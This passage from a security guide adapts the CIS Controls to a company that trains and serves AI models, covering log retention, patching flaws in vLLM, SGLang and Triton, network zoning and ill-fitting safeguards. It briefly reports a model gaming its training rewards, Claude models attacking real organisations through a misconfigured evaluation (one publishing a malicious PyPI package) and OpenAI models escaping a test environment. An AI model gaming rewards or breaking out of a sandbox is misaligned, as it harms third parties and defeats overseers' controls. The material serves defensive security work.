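In July 2026 the *Times* and other publishers asked the court in their copyright case to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could search its outputs and training data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the publishers first requested 120 million conversations but accepted 20 million. OpenAI allegedly redacted the sample so heavily that the court called it unusable. In early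 November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

A company can prepare for an order to preserve data by designing its deletion program to pause for selected customers, regions or dates. If the program can only be on or off, a dispute about one customer forces the company to keep every customer's text.

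### Ways to keep less text

Redaction removes sensitive items before the gateway writes the log. Software recognises card numbers and API keys fairly reliably because they have fixed formats, but it is less reliable with names, illnesses and business secrets, which don't. If 1% of the example company's requests contain a personal detail and the software removes 98% of those details, it still misses 2,000 a day, or 60,000 in a 30-day log. Stricter redaction misses fewer details but removes more of what an investigator needs, as allegedly happened with OpenAI's sample.

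Sampling keeps the text of only some requests. If the gateway keeps a random fraction s, the probability that it keeps at least one of n related requests is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 1%, the log shrinks to 400 MB a day.

| Related requests | Chance that a 1% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

A sample of request text is therefore useful for studying large campaigns but almost useless for investigating a single leak. The company can also keep the text of every request that a filter flags. If the filter flags 0.5% of requests, this adds 50,000 requests, or 200 MB, a day. The company will also keep private text from harmless requests flagged by mistake, so it should measure how often this happens.

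With a short retention period, the company can log the text of every request while limiting how much a single breach can expose. The period has to be longer than the interval between reviews. With weekly reviews and seven-day retention, the company would delete the text of some requests just as a reviewer noticed them in the metadata. Fourteen days leaves at least a week to investigate and copy the relevant text to a case file before it expires.

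Separate access fits well with the other measures. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the span. Engineers can then look for faults without seeing conversations. Someone who needs the text has to give a reason, and a second person approves the request. The system also logs the access, as safeguard 3.14 requires for sensitive data in general.

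These restrictions must also apply to outside contractors. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed in September 2026. They allege that people at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. A company will find such an accusation hard to answer if it can't list everyone who has read its content log.

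For the example company, reasonable limits might look like this:

| Record | Keep for at least | Delete after | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway metadata | 90 days | One year | Security and billing staff |
| Full text of requests | 14 days | 30 days | Named security staff, with a second person's approval |
| Text in a case file | Until the case closes | 90 days after it closes | The investigators |
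| Job, registry and dataset records | While any descendant model is in service | One year after the last one retires | Security staff and the teams concerned |

A year of gateway metadata takes up about 1.1 TB. It shows when each customer works, from which addresses and how much, so it needs a deletion date too, even though it contains no conversations.

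## Configuration, patching and network separation

An intruder usually needs a way in, such as an insecure setting or an unpatched flaw, and a network that lets them move between machines. CIS covers settings in Control 4, vulnerabilities in Control 7, network equipment in Control 12 and network monitoring in Control 13. IG1 includes seven of the 12 safeguards in Control 4 and four of the seven in Control 7, but only one of the eight in Control 12 and none of the 11 in Control 13. A small company can therefore meet IG1 with its laptops, training nodes and inference servers on one undivided network.

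### Settings guides for the stack

Safeguard 4.1 requires a documented process for configuring machines and software securely. Safeguard 16.7, which starts at IG2, adds industry-recommended hardening templates for servers, databases, containers and cloud services. CIS publishes its own templates, called CIS Benchmarks. Each lists recommended settings for a single product and explains how to check them.

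| Part of the stack | CIS Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Operating system of a node | Yes, for Ubuntu, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and other Linux distributions |
| Containers | Yes, for Docker |
| Orchestrator | Yes for Kubernetes, apparently none for Slurm |
| Rented machines | Yes, for the large cloud providers |
| GPU driver and container toolkit | Apparently none |
| Serving software and Ray | Apparently none |

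Some recommendations conflict with how GPU clusters work. The Kubernetes Benchmark advises against privileged containers, which have nearly full control of their node, but the software that installs GPU drivers on Kubernetes nodes normally runs in one. A company can allow privileged containers in a single namespace and refuse them everywhere else.

CIS recommends building a standard image by installing the operating system, patches and applications, running a script that applies the security settings, scoring the result, testing it, and storing the image safely. This suits a cluster better than an office. If all 64 of the example company's nodes start from one image, a script can find any node whose settings have drifted.

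Safeguard 4.7, on default accounts, is easy to apply to serving software but often neglected. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that 9.6% of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways scanned on the internet accepted a default master key or required no login.

### Flaws in serving software and GPU containers

In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described a chain of flaws in the Triton server. An error message revealed the name of a private memory area, and Triton let callers use that name without checking whether they were entitled to access the area. An attacker without a login could have taken over the server, stolen its models and altered its responses. NVIDIA fixed the chain in version 25.07, 81 days after Wiz reported it.

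A vLLM flaw from February 2026 leaked a memory address in an error message. Combined with a bug in a video decoder, the leak let an outsider run code on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists 0.14.1 as the fixed version. Requiring an API key didn't prevent the attack, because one path processed the request before checking the key. Only servers running a video model were affected, so a company with an accurate inventory could have ruled out most of its servers within minutes.

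The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to a node's GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw, disclosed in July 2025, in a helper program that runs with full privileges on the node. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, so a malicious image could take control of the node and reach the data and models of everyone else using it. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw, and operators who couldn't upgrade could turn the helper off. Wiz notes that internet exposure is irrelevant to this patch's priority, because the attack arrives inside an image. It also recommends separating customers with at least one barrier stronger than containers, such as virtual machines.

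Inference programs often consist of several processes that exchange messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Oligo Security found that several projects accepted these messages without authentication and decoded them with pickle, the format that can run code when a program loads it. Anyone who could reach the port could therefore run code on the server. The flaw spread because developers copied the code from project to project. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

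| Project | Fixed | How |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024 | JSON, a text format, replaced pickle |
| vLLM | May 2025 | A new engine without the flaw became the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Each message needs a code that proves its origin |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | A data-only format replaced pickle |
| SGLang | Only partly, when Oligo published | – |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Not when Oligo published | – |

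SGLang, a serving program similar to vLLM, still had this problem in 2026. In March, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, described two more places where SGLang decoded unauthenticated messages with pickle. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) lists version 0.5.10 as the fix for one of them. CERT/CC reported three further flaws in May, when there was no patch and the maintainers had not replied. In mid-July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described the same pattern in a backup function.

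On 30 July, CERT/CC published six more flaws in SGLang. Together, they let an outsider run code, read files, obtain API keys and copy all the model's weights, in most cases without logging in. No patch existed then, although the maintainers had begun to replace pickle. Operators could switch off pickle for internal messages, but it was on by default.

Malicious models can exploit serving software too. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, in how SGLang handles chat templates. A chat template is a short text file that comes with a model and determines how a conversation is laid out. Versions of SGLang before 0.5.11 didn't restrict what the template could do, so a malicious one could run code. A company that accepted only safetensors weights would still have been vulnerable, because the template is a separate file.

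These flaws suggest what a company should put in its own template for serving software, given that no Benchmark covers it.

| Setting | Flaws it would have blocked or made harder to exploit |
|---|---|
| Accept internal messages only on a private address | The ZeroMQ flaws |
| Forward only the paths that customers need | The vLLM video flaw, SGLang's weight theft |
| Replace detailed error messages with a generic one at the gateway | The Triton chain, the vLLM video flaw |
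| Turn off functions the model doesn't use (4.8) | SGLang's backup function |
| Load only approved models | SGLang's chat-template flaw |

A correct setting doesn't always take effect. vLLM has an option that forbids running code from a model's repository, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes two model families for which vLLM allowed such code even when the operator had forbidden it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2026) records another vLLM flaw, in which the developers had written a security check as a Python "assert" statement. Python skips these statements in its optimised mode, so operators who turned that mode on also disabled the check. Version 0.22.0 fixed this second flaw. The example company can look for such faults by trying to load a harmless test model that contains code and confirming that the server rejects it.

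### How fast to patch an inference endpoint

Safeguards 7.3 and 7.4, both in IG1, require automated updates of operating systems and applications at least monthly. If a flaw and its fix become public together at a random point in the month, the company stays exposed for 15 days on average with monthly updates. The table assumes that six serious flaws a year affect the company's serving software and that the exposed periods don't overlap.

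| Patching interval | Average wait for a fix | Exposed days in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 90 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 21 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 3 |

Three months is too long to wait when strangers can reach a server, because decoy model servers received their first malicious request within five hours. AI tools have also made flaws easier to find. Shriki and a colleague used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search LiteLLM's source code. They found a way to bypass its login and another flaw that let a logged-in user run code with full control of the system. Attackers can use similar tools on any open-source gateway.

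The numbers assigned to flaws give a rough idea of the volume. The vLLM flaw of February 2026 is number 22778 in that year's series. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes one from October, number 116177, that let outsiders exhaust a server's memory. Organisations reserve these numbers in blocks and leave some unused, so the difference isn't an exact count, but a monthly patching round now involves sorting through far more flaws than it did when CIS chose the interval.

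Inference servers are easy to patch. Engineers can stop sending requests to one copy of the model, restart it from a patched image, check its answers on a fixed set of prompts, and move on to the next. With ten copies and ten minutes for each, the work takes 100 minutes and reduces capacity by a tenth. A reasonable rule is to install fixes within two days if they address serious flaws that a request through the gateway can trigger, and weekly otherwise. Urgent fixes have to skip the three-day cooldown that protects against compromised packages, so someone should check where they came from.

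The company's supplier may release fixes later than the original developers. NVD's record of the February flaw in vLLM shows that Red Hat, which sells packaged versions of the program, was still adding references to its own fixes on 29 June, 147 days after disclosure. A customer who installed every Red Hat update on the day it appeared may still have been exposed for much of that time.

Patching more often doesn't help when no patch exists, as with the SGLang flaws. LMCache, a program that stores intermediate results for serving software to reuse, had the same problem in October. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that outsiders could run code on an LMCache server if its operator had bound it to an address reachable from other machines. CIS advises using other controls against vulnerabilities that have no available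 remedy. For SGLang, CERT/CC recommended restricting access to the service and separating its network from others.

### Patching during a long training run

A monthly update of every node would interrupt a 90-day training run about three times. Engineers are reluctant to interrupt runs, but large ones already stop much more often than that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, about one every 28 hours, for work such as firmware upgrades and configuration changes. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per GPU, the example company's 512 GPUs would have an unplanned stop about every four days.

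In a more recent case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February and resumed from an earlier checkpoint because the model had begun to game its rewards. The decision was unrelated to patching, but it shows how much training a developer may be willing to give up, and a planned stop for a patch loses far less.

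Suppose 56 of the example company's nodes train one model while eight run short jobs. Patching a node takes an hour, and restarting the run takes ten minutes. The company can patch in stages:

1. Staff stop new short jobs on the eight nodes, patch them, and run a brief training test.
2. After the next checkpoint, the orchestrator pauses the main run and restarts it with these eight nodes in place of eight unpatched ones.
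3. Staff patch the eight nodes that the run has released, and repeat the exchange until all are done.

Seven exchanges cover the 56 nodes and pause the run for 70 minutes in total. Stopping everything at once would take just as long, with an hour for the patches and ten minutes for the restart. With the staged method, a faulty driver affects only eight nodes at first, but the run uses mixed versions for several hours, which some GPU libraries may not support. Either way, a monthly round takes about 0.16% of the training time. If the company makes each exchange when a hardware failure has already stopped the run, seven exchanges take about a month and add almost no downtime.

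A better argument against patching is that a new driver or math library may slow the run or slightly change its results. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the training program and its libraries fixed inside the job's container and patching only the node it runs on. The container toolkit and most of the operating system have little effect on the calculation, but the GPU driver may have more, so it needs a longer test.

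Training nodes are also less exposed than inference servers, since customers can't send them requests. If only the company's own staff submit jobs and the images come from a checked source, most patches can wait for the monthly round. If outsiders' images may run on the nodes, a flaw like the one in the container toolkit is worth stopping the job at the next checkpoint to patch. Notebooks don't need this flexibility in timing, and FINOS recommends automatic scheduled upgrades for them.

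### Network zones for the example company

Safeguard 12.2 requires a network architecture that addresses segmentation, least privilege and availability. Safeguard 13.4 requires filtering between network segments "where appropriate", and 16.8 requires separate production and non-production systems. All three start at IG2. An ordinary software company's non-production systems hold test data and can be less secure. A training cluster is also non-production, since no customer uses it, but it holds customer records and nearly finished models. The example company should therefore protect it as strongly as production and divide its network further.

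| Zone | What it contains | Where it may open connections |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The gateway and its key database | Serving (prompts only), logs |
| Serving | Serving nodes | Model store (read only), management, logs |
| Training | Training nodes, datasets, checkpoints | Model store, management, logs |
| Evaluation | Candidate models and the tools that test them | Model store, management, logs |
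| Model store | Registry, approved weights, approved packages | Logs |
| Intake | Machines that download and check outside files | Named sites on the internet, model store, logs |
| Management | Orchestrator, release pipeline, administrators' machines | Every zone except the office |
| Logs | The append-only log store | Nowhere |
| Office | Laptops, e-mail, business software | The internet, management (job submission only), logs |

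A firewall blocks everything else. Only the gateway accepts connections from the internet, and it replies to customers over the connections they opened. The nodes need to reach management because the orchestrator's software on each node reports to the central server, but the containers on those nodes should not have access to that path. Management may send entries to the log store but not administer it.

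An intruder who takes over a serving node through a flaw like the one in vLLM can read the model on that node and try to attack the model store, the orchestrator and the log store, but has no route to the training data or the internet. Stolen weights would have to leave through the gateway, where the cap on outbound bandwidth would slow the transfer.

Traffic among nine zones can flow in 72 directions, and the table permits 23 of them. A script can try all 72 every night and report any connection that succeeds when it shouldn't. CIS notes that staff often make exceptions to firewall rules and forget to remove them, and this test can reveal those exceptions. The diagram in safeguard 12.4 needs a review only once a year, and it shows the intended network, which may differ from the real one.

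### Monitoring the training network

Control 13 also requires logs of traffic flows (13.6) and tools that inspect traffic for signs of attack (13.3). Both work in most of these zones but fail on the fast network that connects GPUs during training.

In an ordinary connection, a program passes its data to the operating system, which divides it into packets that firewalls and monitoring tools on the node can examine. Training networks usually use remote direct memory access (RDMA) instead. The program registers an area of memory with the network card, which then copies data directly into another node's memory. The data bypasses the operating system on both nodes, so tools that rely on the operating system can detect at most the connection being set up.

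Inspecting the traffic at a switch is hardly more practical. InfiniBand, a common type of training network, has its own packet format, which most inspection tools can't read. RDMA can also run over Ethernet, but the volume of traffic is still too large to inspect. If each of the example company's 512 GPUs has a 400 Gb/s card, the network can carry about 205 Tb/s, which would require 2,048 inspection devices that each handle 100 Gb/s. The traffic would also consist of long arrays of numbers, with no known attack pattern for the devices to match.

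The company has to rely on separation instead of inspection. The training network should have no route to any other network. The switches can divide it into partitions so that nodes working on different jobs can't exchange data. The orchestrator should assign whole nodes to a job so that two teams don't share a network card. On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager assigns the partitions. Anyone who controls the subnet manager can connect any two nodes, so it belongs in the management zone.

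Switches also count the data that passes through each port. The company can compare these counts with the scheduler's records and investigate a node that sends gigabytes when it has no job. The counts don't show what the node sent, and they don't help against an intruder inside a running job, who can reach the memory that the job's other nodes have shared. The company therefore still needs to check images and control who may submit jobs.

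### Test environments wrongly connected to the internet

Wrong assumptions about a network can cause harm even when nobody has broken in. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had attacked real organisations during security tests. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. In one case the model published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

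Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had noticed the open connection. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in the first review because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also describes failings in the models' behaviour, but believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

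The CIS safeguards don't clearly require companies to restrict outbound traffic from servers. Safeguard 4.5 requires a firewall on laptops that blocks everything except permitted traffic, but Safeguard 4.4 requires only "a firewall on servers", so a server that can open connections to any address may still pass an audit. Safeguard 13.4, which requires filtering between network segments, would cover outbound traffic, but it starts at IG2 and applies only "where appropriate". For machines that run untrusted code or test AI agents, a company should read 4.4 and 13.4 as requiring it to block all outbound traffic by default.

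Anthropic had already set its own clusters to block outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where it had largely relied on the environment's configuration alone. It now asks partners to run security tests without internet access by default, to allow only the connection to the model's API, and to verify these restrictions before every evaluation.

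The example company can automate such a check. Before each test, a program in the evaluation zone tries to reach a company-owned server on the internet, by name and by address, over every protocol the nodes support. If any attempt succeeds, the test doesn't start. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to change a firewall rule, so the program should repeat the check every few minutes. The firewall's flow logs provide a second check. The evaluation zone should never contact an outside address, so a single connection to one is enough reason to stop the test, and false alarms should be rare.

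Like the cap on outbound bandwidth, the filter should run on separate equipment, because a model may break out of its test environment. OpenAI's models did so by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. When a partner runs the tests, the company's firewall doesn't filter traffic on the partner's network, so the company should ask for the results of the same check before sending a model there.

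## Safeguards that fit machine-learning systems poorly

Many CIS safeguards work on a training cluster once a company shortens an interval, such as the monthly one for patching, or extends a definition. Others fit badly even with such changes. Some apply to equipment that a cluster doesn't have, and some aren't worth implementing. Some are designed for a person at a keyboard, and a company can formally comply with others without removing the risk.

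CIS has become more cautious about how well the CIS Controls suit AI. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written mainly for small and medium-sized businesses, maintained that "systems are still secured the same way". In April 2026, CIS said that AI systems have a level of autonomy that traditional controls were never designed to manage. The earlier view is reasonable for a business that uses AI as an office tool, but less so for one that trains models. Replacing the Controls wouldn't help, because frameworks written for AI assume that traditional security is already in place, as Ventura (2026) notes. A company that skips a safeguard therefore needs another way to achieve that safeguard's purpose.

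### What supercomputer specialists changed

Supercomputers are designed much like training clusters, so their operators faced these problems earlier. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on adapting to supercomputers the standard set of security measures that NIST, the US standards institute, selects from its catalogue for moderate-risk federal systems. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), published on 4 May 2026 (NIST, 2026), lists training AI models among its uses.

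The 2025 draft covers 288 measures and adapts 60 of them, the same number as the final version. It leaves the other 228 (79%) unchanged, including all 13 on incident response, and classifies only two as inapplicable. This is good evidence that most general security measures also apply to clusters, because several of the authors' institutions run clusters and none of them had a reason to defend the CIS Controls.

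| CIS safeguard | Draft advice on the nearest NIST measure |
|---|---|
| 2.7, script allowlist | May be impractical where users write their own software |
| 3.10, encryption in transit | A private network can replace encryption between nodes |
| 4.3, session locking | Longer time limits, and no forced logout while a job runs |
| 7.5, vulnerability scans | Scanning one of several identical nodes may be enough |
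| 8.2, audit logs | Remove duplicates and log the management systems in most detail |
| 10.1, anti-malware | Adapt it to each zone if it slows the system |
| 11.2, backups | Configuration and critical project data come first |
| 14.9, role-specific training | Cluster-specific training for users and administrators |

Some of this advice suits a research centre better than a company whose main asset is a model. Guo and colleagues justify limited backups partly by saying that intermediate results have little innate value, but a late checkpoint is a nearly finished model. They also treat storage logging as a low priority, whereas the example company should log every read of its weights.

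### Equipment that a cluster doesn't have

By a rough count, 12 of the 153 safeguards concern only e-mail, browsers, laptops or phones. Safeguard 4.10, for example, requires laptops to lock after at most 20 failed logins and phones after at most ten, and 4.11 covers wiping lost devices remotely. Six of the 12 are in Control 9, on e-mail and web browsers. The remaining safeguard in that Control, 9.3, applies to nodes because it requires web-address filters for all enterprise assets. CIS suggests filtering by category or reputation, or using a blocklist. Training nodes contact few outside addresses, so it is safer to permit only those.

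An auditor can mark the 12 safeguards as not applicable to the cluster, but the company still needs them elsewhere. In Dark Reading's *Security Is a Second-Class Citizen in High-Performance Computing*, Yang Guo of NIST says that securing a supercomputer isn't as simple as installing antivirus software and scanning e-mails. Guo gives priority to securing containers and clearing what one project leaves on a node before the next starts. But the cluster's users still read e-mail and open their notebooks in a browser. A malicious browser extension can read whatever a notebook displays, including a pasted storage key. Safeguard 9.4 restricts extensions but starts at IG2, so a small company that trains models should adopt it early.

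A company that tests AI agents on web tasks also runs browsers in its evaluation zone, so Safeguards 9.1 (supported browsers only) and 9.4 apply there too.

### Anti-malware agents on training nodes

Safeguard 10.1, which belongs to IG1, requires anti-malware software "on all enterprise assets", with no qualifier. Safeguards 13.2 and 13.7 call for more capable tools that detect or block intrusions on individual machines, but only "where appropriate and/or supported". An operator could therefore justify leaving these tools off the training nodes, but could not justify leaving off anti-malware software.

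These tools normally run as host agents, programs that stay active on a machine and inspect its files and processes. An agent occasionally takes processor time or disk access from other programs. The delay is rarely noticeable on an office server. In synchronous training, however, all GPUs must finish a step and combine their results before any can start the next, so an agent that delays one node makes all the others wait.

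Suppose an agent interrupts each node in a given step with probability p, independently of the other nodes. The step avoids interruption only if all N nodes do, which has probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one node is interrupted is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Chance for one node (p) | 8 nodes | 64 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 63% |
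| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | Over 99.99% |

The slowdown also depends on how long each interruption lasts. If a step takes five seconds and an interruption adds one, a delayed step takes 20% longer. With p = 0.1%, training slows by 0.02% on a single node, 1.2% on 64 nodes and 13% on 1,000. Interruptions in different parts of the same step can add up, so the slowdown on 1,000 nodes could reach 20%. If each interruption lasted only 50 milliseconds, these slowdowns would be 20 times smaller.

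The values of p and the delay are invented. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) gives no overhead figures for such tools and advises operators to measure each tool's overhead. Operators should test on a large part of the cluster, because in this example a test on one node would understate the slowdown on 64 nodes by a factor of about 60. If all 64 agents did their work during the same step, once every 1,000 steps, the slowdown would fall back to 0.02%.

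At GPU rental prices, a 1.2% slowdown costs the example company about $450 to $600 a day. A company of this size can afford that, so the slowdown alone is a weak reason to leave agents off its training nodes, though it becomes a strong reason at 1,000 nodes.

A better reason is that an agent detects only some of the likely attacks on a training node. It would probably detect a common cryptocurrency miner, like those on the exposed Ray clusters. It is much less likely to detect a researcher's account copying a checkpoint with a few lines of Python, because training programs read checkpoints all the time. It also can't inspect data that network cards copy directly between nodes. The agent adds a risk too, because it runs with high privileges on every node and updates itself automatically, as 10.2 requires for its malware signatures, so a faulty or malicious update could reach the whole cluster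 at once.

Guo and colleagues don't exempt clusters from malware protection. They consider real-time scanning of processes the most effective approach, but find that periodic scans of large file systems are often infeasible. The example company can install agents on laptops, administrators' machines, notebook servers and serving nodes. Copies of a served model run independently, so an interruption to one delays only the requests it is handling. For the training nodes, the company can run the checks elsewhere or at other times.

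| Alternative check | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Scanning each container image before launch | Code that the job downloads or writes later |
| Scanning files when someone writes them to shared storage | Malware that the scanner doesn't yet recognise |
| Scanning a node between jobs | Programs that ran only during a job |
| Monitoring traffic from the network card | Harmful programs that send nothing |

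Image scanning takes little work if many jobs share an image. If the company's 300 daily jobs use ten images, it scans those ten instead of watching 300 jobs. NIST warns that some auditing tools can't see inside containers, so the scanner has to support them. Monitoring from the network card requires a card with its own processor, which can run the monitoring software separately from the node's operating system. This would make it harder for an intruder who controls the node to turn the monitoring off.

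None of these checks meets the literal wording of 10.1. The company should record the training nodes as an exception and list the measures it uses instead.

### Allowlists for research scripts

Safeguard 2.7, in IG3, requires technical controls that let only authorised scripts run, and gives Python files as an example. In an office, administrators write most scripts and rarely change them, whereas researchers on a training cluster write and change scripts all day.

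If half of the example company's 300 daily short jobs use a new or altered script and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews will take 25 hours a day. That would require about three people working full time, and they would probably soon approve scripts without reading them. Guo and colleagues say an explicit list of allowed software may be impractical where users develop their own software, because someone would have to update the list continuously.

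The company could automate approval instead. CIS names digital signatures and version control as suitable methods, so a submission tool that saves and signs every script would arguably meet the safeguard. The saved copies would help investigators trace a faulty model. But the tool would also sign an intruder's script if the intruder used a researcher's account, and it would miss code typed into a notebook cell because that code isn't a separate file.

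For supercomputers, the draft overlay recommends running users' programs without special privileges and says operators should consider separating projects from one another. Users may install software in their own folders but not in the shared default location. Integrity checks cover only the system's own software.

MIT also limits new users of its campus system to about two nodes, or 96 processor cores, and gives them more after staff have observed their work, according to HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023). This reduces the damage from a badly written program or a stolen new account used for cryptocurrency mining. It does little to stop someone from stealing a model checkpoint, because a single node is enough to read the file and send it elsewhere. Preventing that theft depends on storage permissions and restrictions on outbound traffic.

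Script allowlisting works well for the release pipeline, the orchestrator's own scripts and the serving containers. Reviewing five changed pipeline scripts a week takes less than an hour, and an unauthorised change to one of them could affect every customer.

### Tools that search for sensitive data

Safeguard 3.13, also in IG3, calls for an automated tool that identifies all the sensitive data a company stores, processes or transmits and updates the data inventory. CIS gives a host-based data-loss-prevention (DLP) tool as an example. These tools usually search for confidentiality labels, fingerprints of known documents, or patterns such as card numbers.

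Model weights contain no fixed pattern for a data loss prevention (DLP) tool to detect. The tool could recognise the header of a safetensors file, but a thief can remove the header. Fingerprints work only while the file stays the same, and a thief can change the whole file by reducing each weight from 16 bits to four or by encrypting the file before sending it.

Training data has the opposite problem of containing too many apparent matches. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, and one in ten random 16-digit numbers has a valid one. If a dataset contains a million 16-digit numbers that aren't card numbers, a tool that relies on the check digit alone will report about 100,000 of them.

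The volume of data is another obstacle. The example company's 30 checkpoints total about 29 TB, which takes eight hours to read at 1 GB per second. If each of the 64 nodes ran its own agent and scanned the shared storage, they would read the same data 64 times, or about 1.9 PB in total. Guo and colleagues warn about this duplication in malware scanning. NIST notes that supercomputer storage can easily hold a petabyte or more, and one pass over a petabyte at the same speed takes almost 12 days.

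The company can use DLP tools on laptops and business applications, where documents and customer lists are the main concern. For weights and checkpoints, it can rely on the training program's inventory entries and run a nightly search for files above 1 GB outside the approved folders. The search needs only file names and sizes. It would miss a model split into small pieces, but it would find most of the forgotten copies that Safeguard 3.13 is meant to reveal.

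### Safeguards that assume a person at a keyboard

Safeguard 4.3 requires a computer with a general-purpose operating system to lock its session after at most 15 minutes of inactivity. This stops a passer-by from using an unattended laptop. But no one sits at a training node, and a remote session may be idle because its owner is waiting for a two-day job. If an administrator applies the rule by disconnecting idle sessions, any program that depends on the session may stop too.

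Guo and colleagues recommend separating the login session from the programs it starts. With tools such as GNU Screen or tmux, a researcher can disconnect while a program keeps running and reconnect later. The company can then close idle sessions without losing work, and the screen lock on the researcher's laptop protects the sessions that remain open. On compute nodes, the draft advises keeping a user's access until the job ends. It also reports that operators often set no limit on how long a user can go before logging in again. That is a poor choice for the example company, because a thief could use a stolen session indefinitely. API keys pose a similar problem, since no one is present to confirm a second factor.

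Control 14 covers staff training and has eight of the 56 safeguards in IG1, more than any other Control. Its topics include phishing, passwords, data handling and insecure networks, all useful to researchers. Safeguard 14.7 trains staff to report missing security updates. This makes sense for their laptops but less sense for nodes, where a script can compare versions far more reliably.

Safeguard 14.9 adds training for specific roles, but only from IG2 upward. Researchers would benefit from half an hour of training on keeping storage keys out of notebooks, treating pickle files as programs, and checking who can read a checkpoint folder. The draft overlay also recommends teaching users which data the operator backs up.

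Security awareness training can't cover every account on the cluster, because many belong to programs, such as AI agents that submit jobs. Instructions in an agent's prompt may help, but they don't enforce anything, so the company has to limit the agent through its permissions.

### Incident plans and penetration tests

In Control 17, IG1 requires a company to name an incident manager and a backup, keep a contact list, and tell staff how to report incidents. A small company can do this in an afternoon. The response process (17.4) is required only from IG2, although CIS writes that without a documented plan it is almost impossible to know the right procedures.

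An ordinary incident response plan may be of little use if someone steals a model. Staff can isolate a machine, restore its files and reset its passwords, but they can't get copied weights back. The plan should specify who may take the model offline and who may stop a training run. Lost training time is expensive, so an engineer on night duty who lacks clear authority may hesitate to stop a run. The contact list should include the GPU provider.

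Preserving evidence is harder on a cluster than in an office. CIS criticises companies that respond to an intrusion by reinstalling the machine and moving on, but reinstalling is also the routine repair for a faulty node. NIST strongly recommends clearing nodes between jobs, for example by rebooting them and resetting their GPUs, which also removes traces of an intruder. NIST considers installing forensic tools on every node unreasonable. The example company could keep a spare node to replace a suspect one. Staff would disconnect the suspect node but leave it switched on to preserve its main memory. Copying 2 TB of memory at 1 GB per second would take 33 minutes.

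Safeguard 17.7 requires a yearly exercise. A suitable scenario is a storage log that shows an unexpected account reading 140 GB overnight. The exercise would show whether anyone receives the alert, can identify the account's owner and knows who decides what to do next.

Control 18, on penetration testing, has no safeguards in IG1. IG2 adds a yearly external test, in which hired specialists try to break in, and IG3 adds an internal one. A tester who receives only the company's public addresses may examine the website and the gateway, find nothing serious, and never reach the orchestrator or the registry. The company could then show an auditor a clean report that reveals little about how well its weights are protected. CIS recommends that the scope include at least the assets with the most valuable information, which should rule out such a narrow test.

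The internal test is more informative for a company that trains models. The tester can start with an ordinary researcher's account and try to reach the production weights. CIS warns that tests may shut down unstable systems or corrupt data, which on a cluster could halt the main training run. Guo and colleagues note that a full-size copy for testing is usually impractical. The example company can limit the test to the eight nodes it reserves for short jobs, put a dummy model in the registry as the target, and exclude attacks meant to overload a system. The orchestrator and storage are still shared, so the test should begin just after a checkpoint. Guo and colleagues also advise choosing assessors who know such systems.

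### Small companies with valuable models

A ten-person company looks like an IG1 company because of its size and staffing, even if it has trained a model other companies would like to steal. IG1 includes nothing from Control 13 (network monitoring), Control 16 (application security) or Control 18 (penetration testing). A company that did only what IG1 requires wouldn't have to check the origin of the packages it builds on.

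This company doesn't belong in IG1, which is meant for organisations with data of low sensitivity. A company that chose IG1 only because it is small would be misreading the definition.

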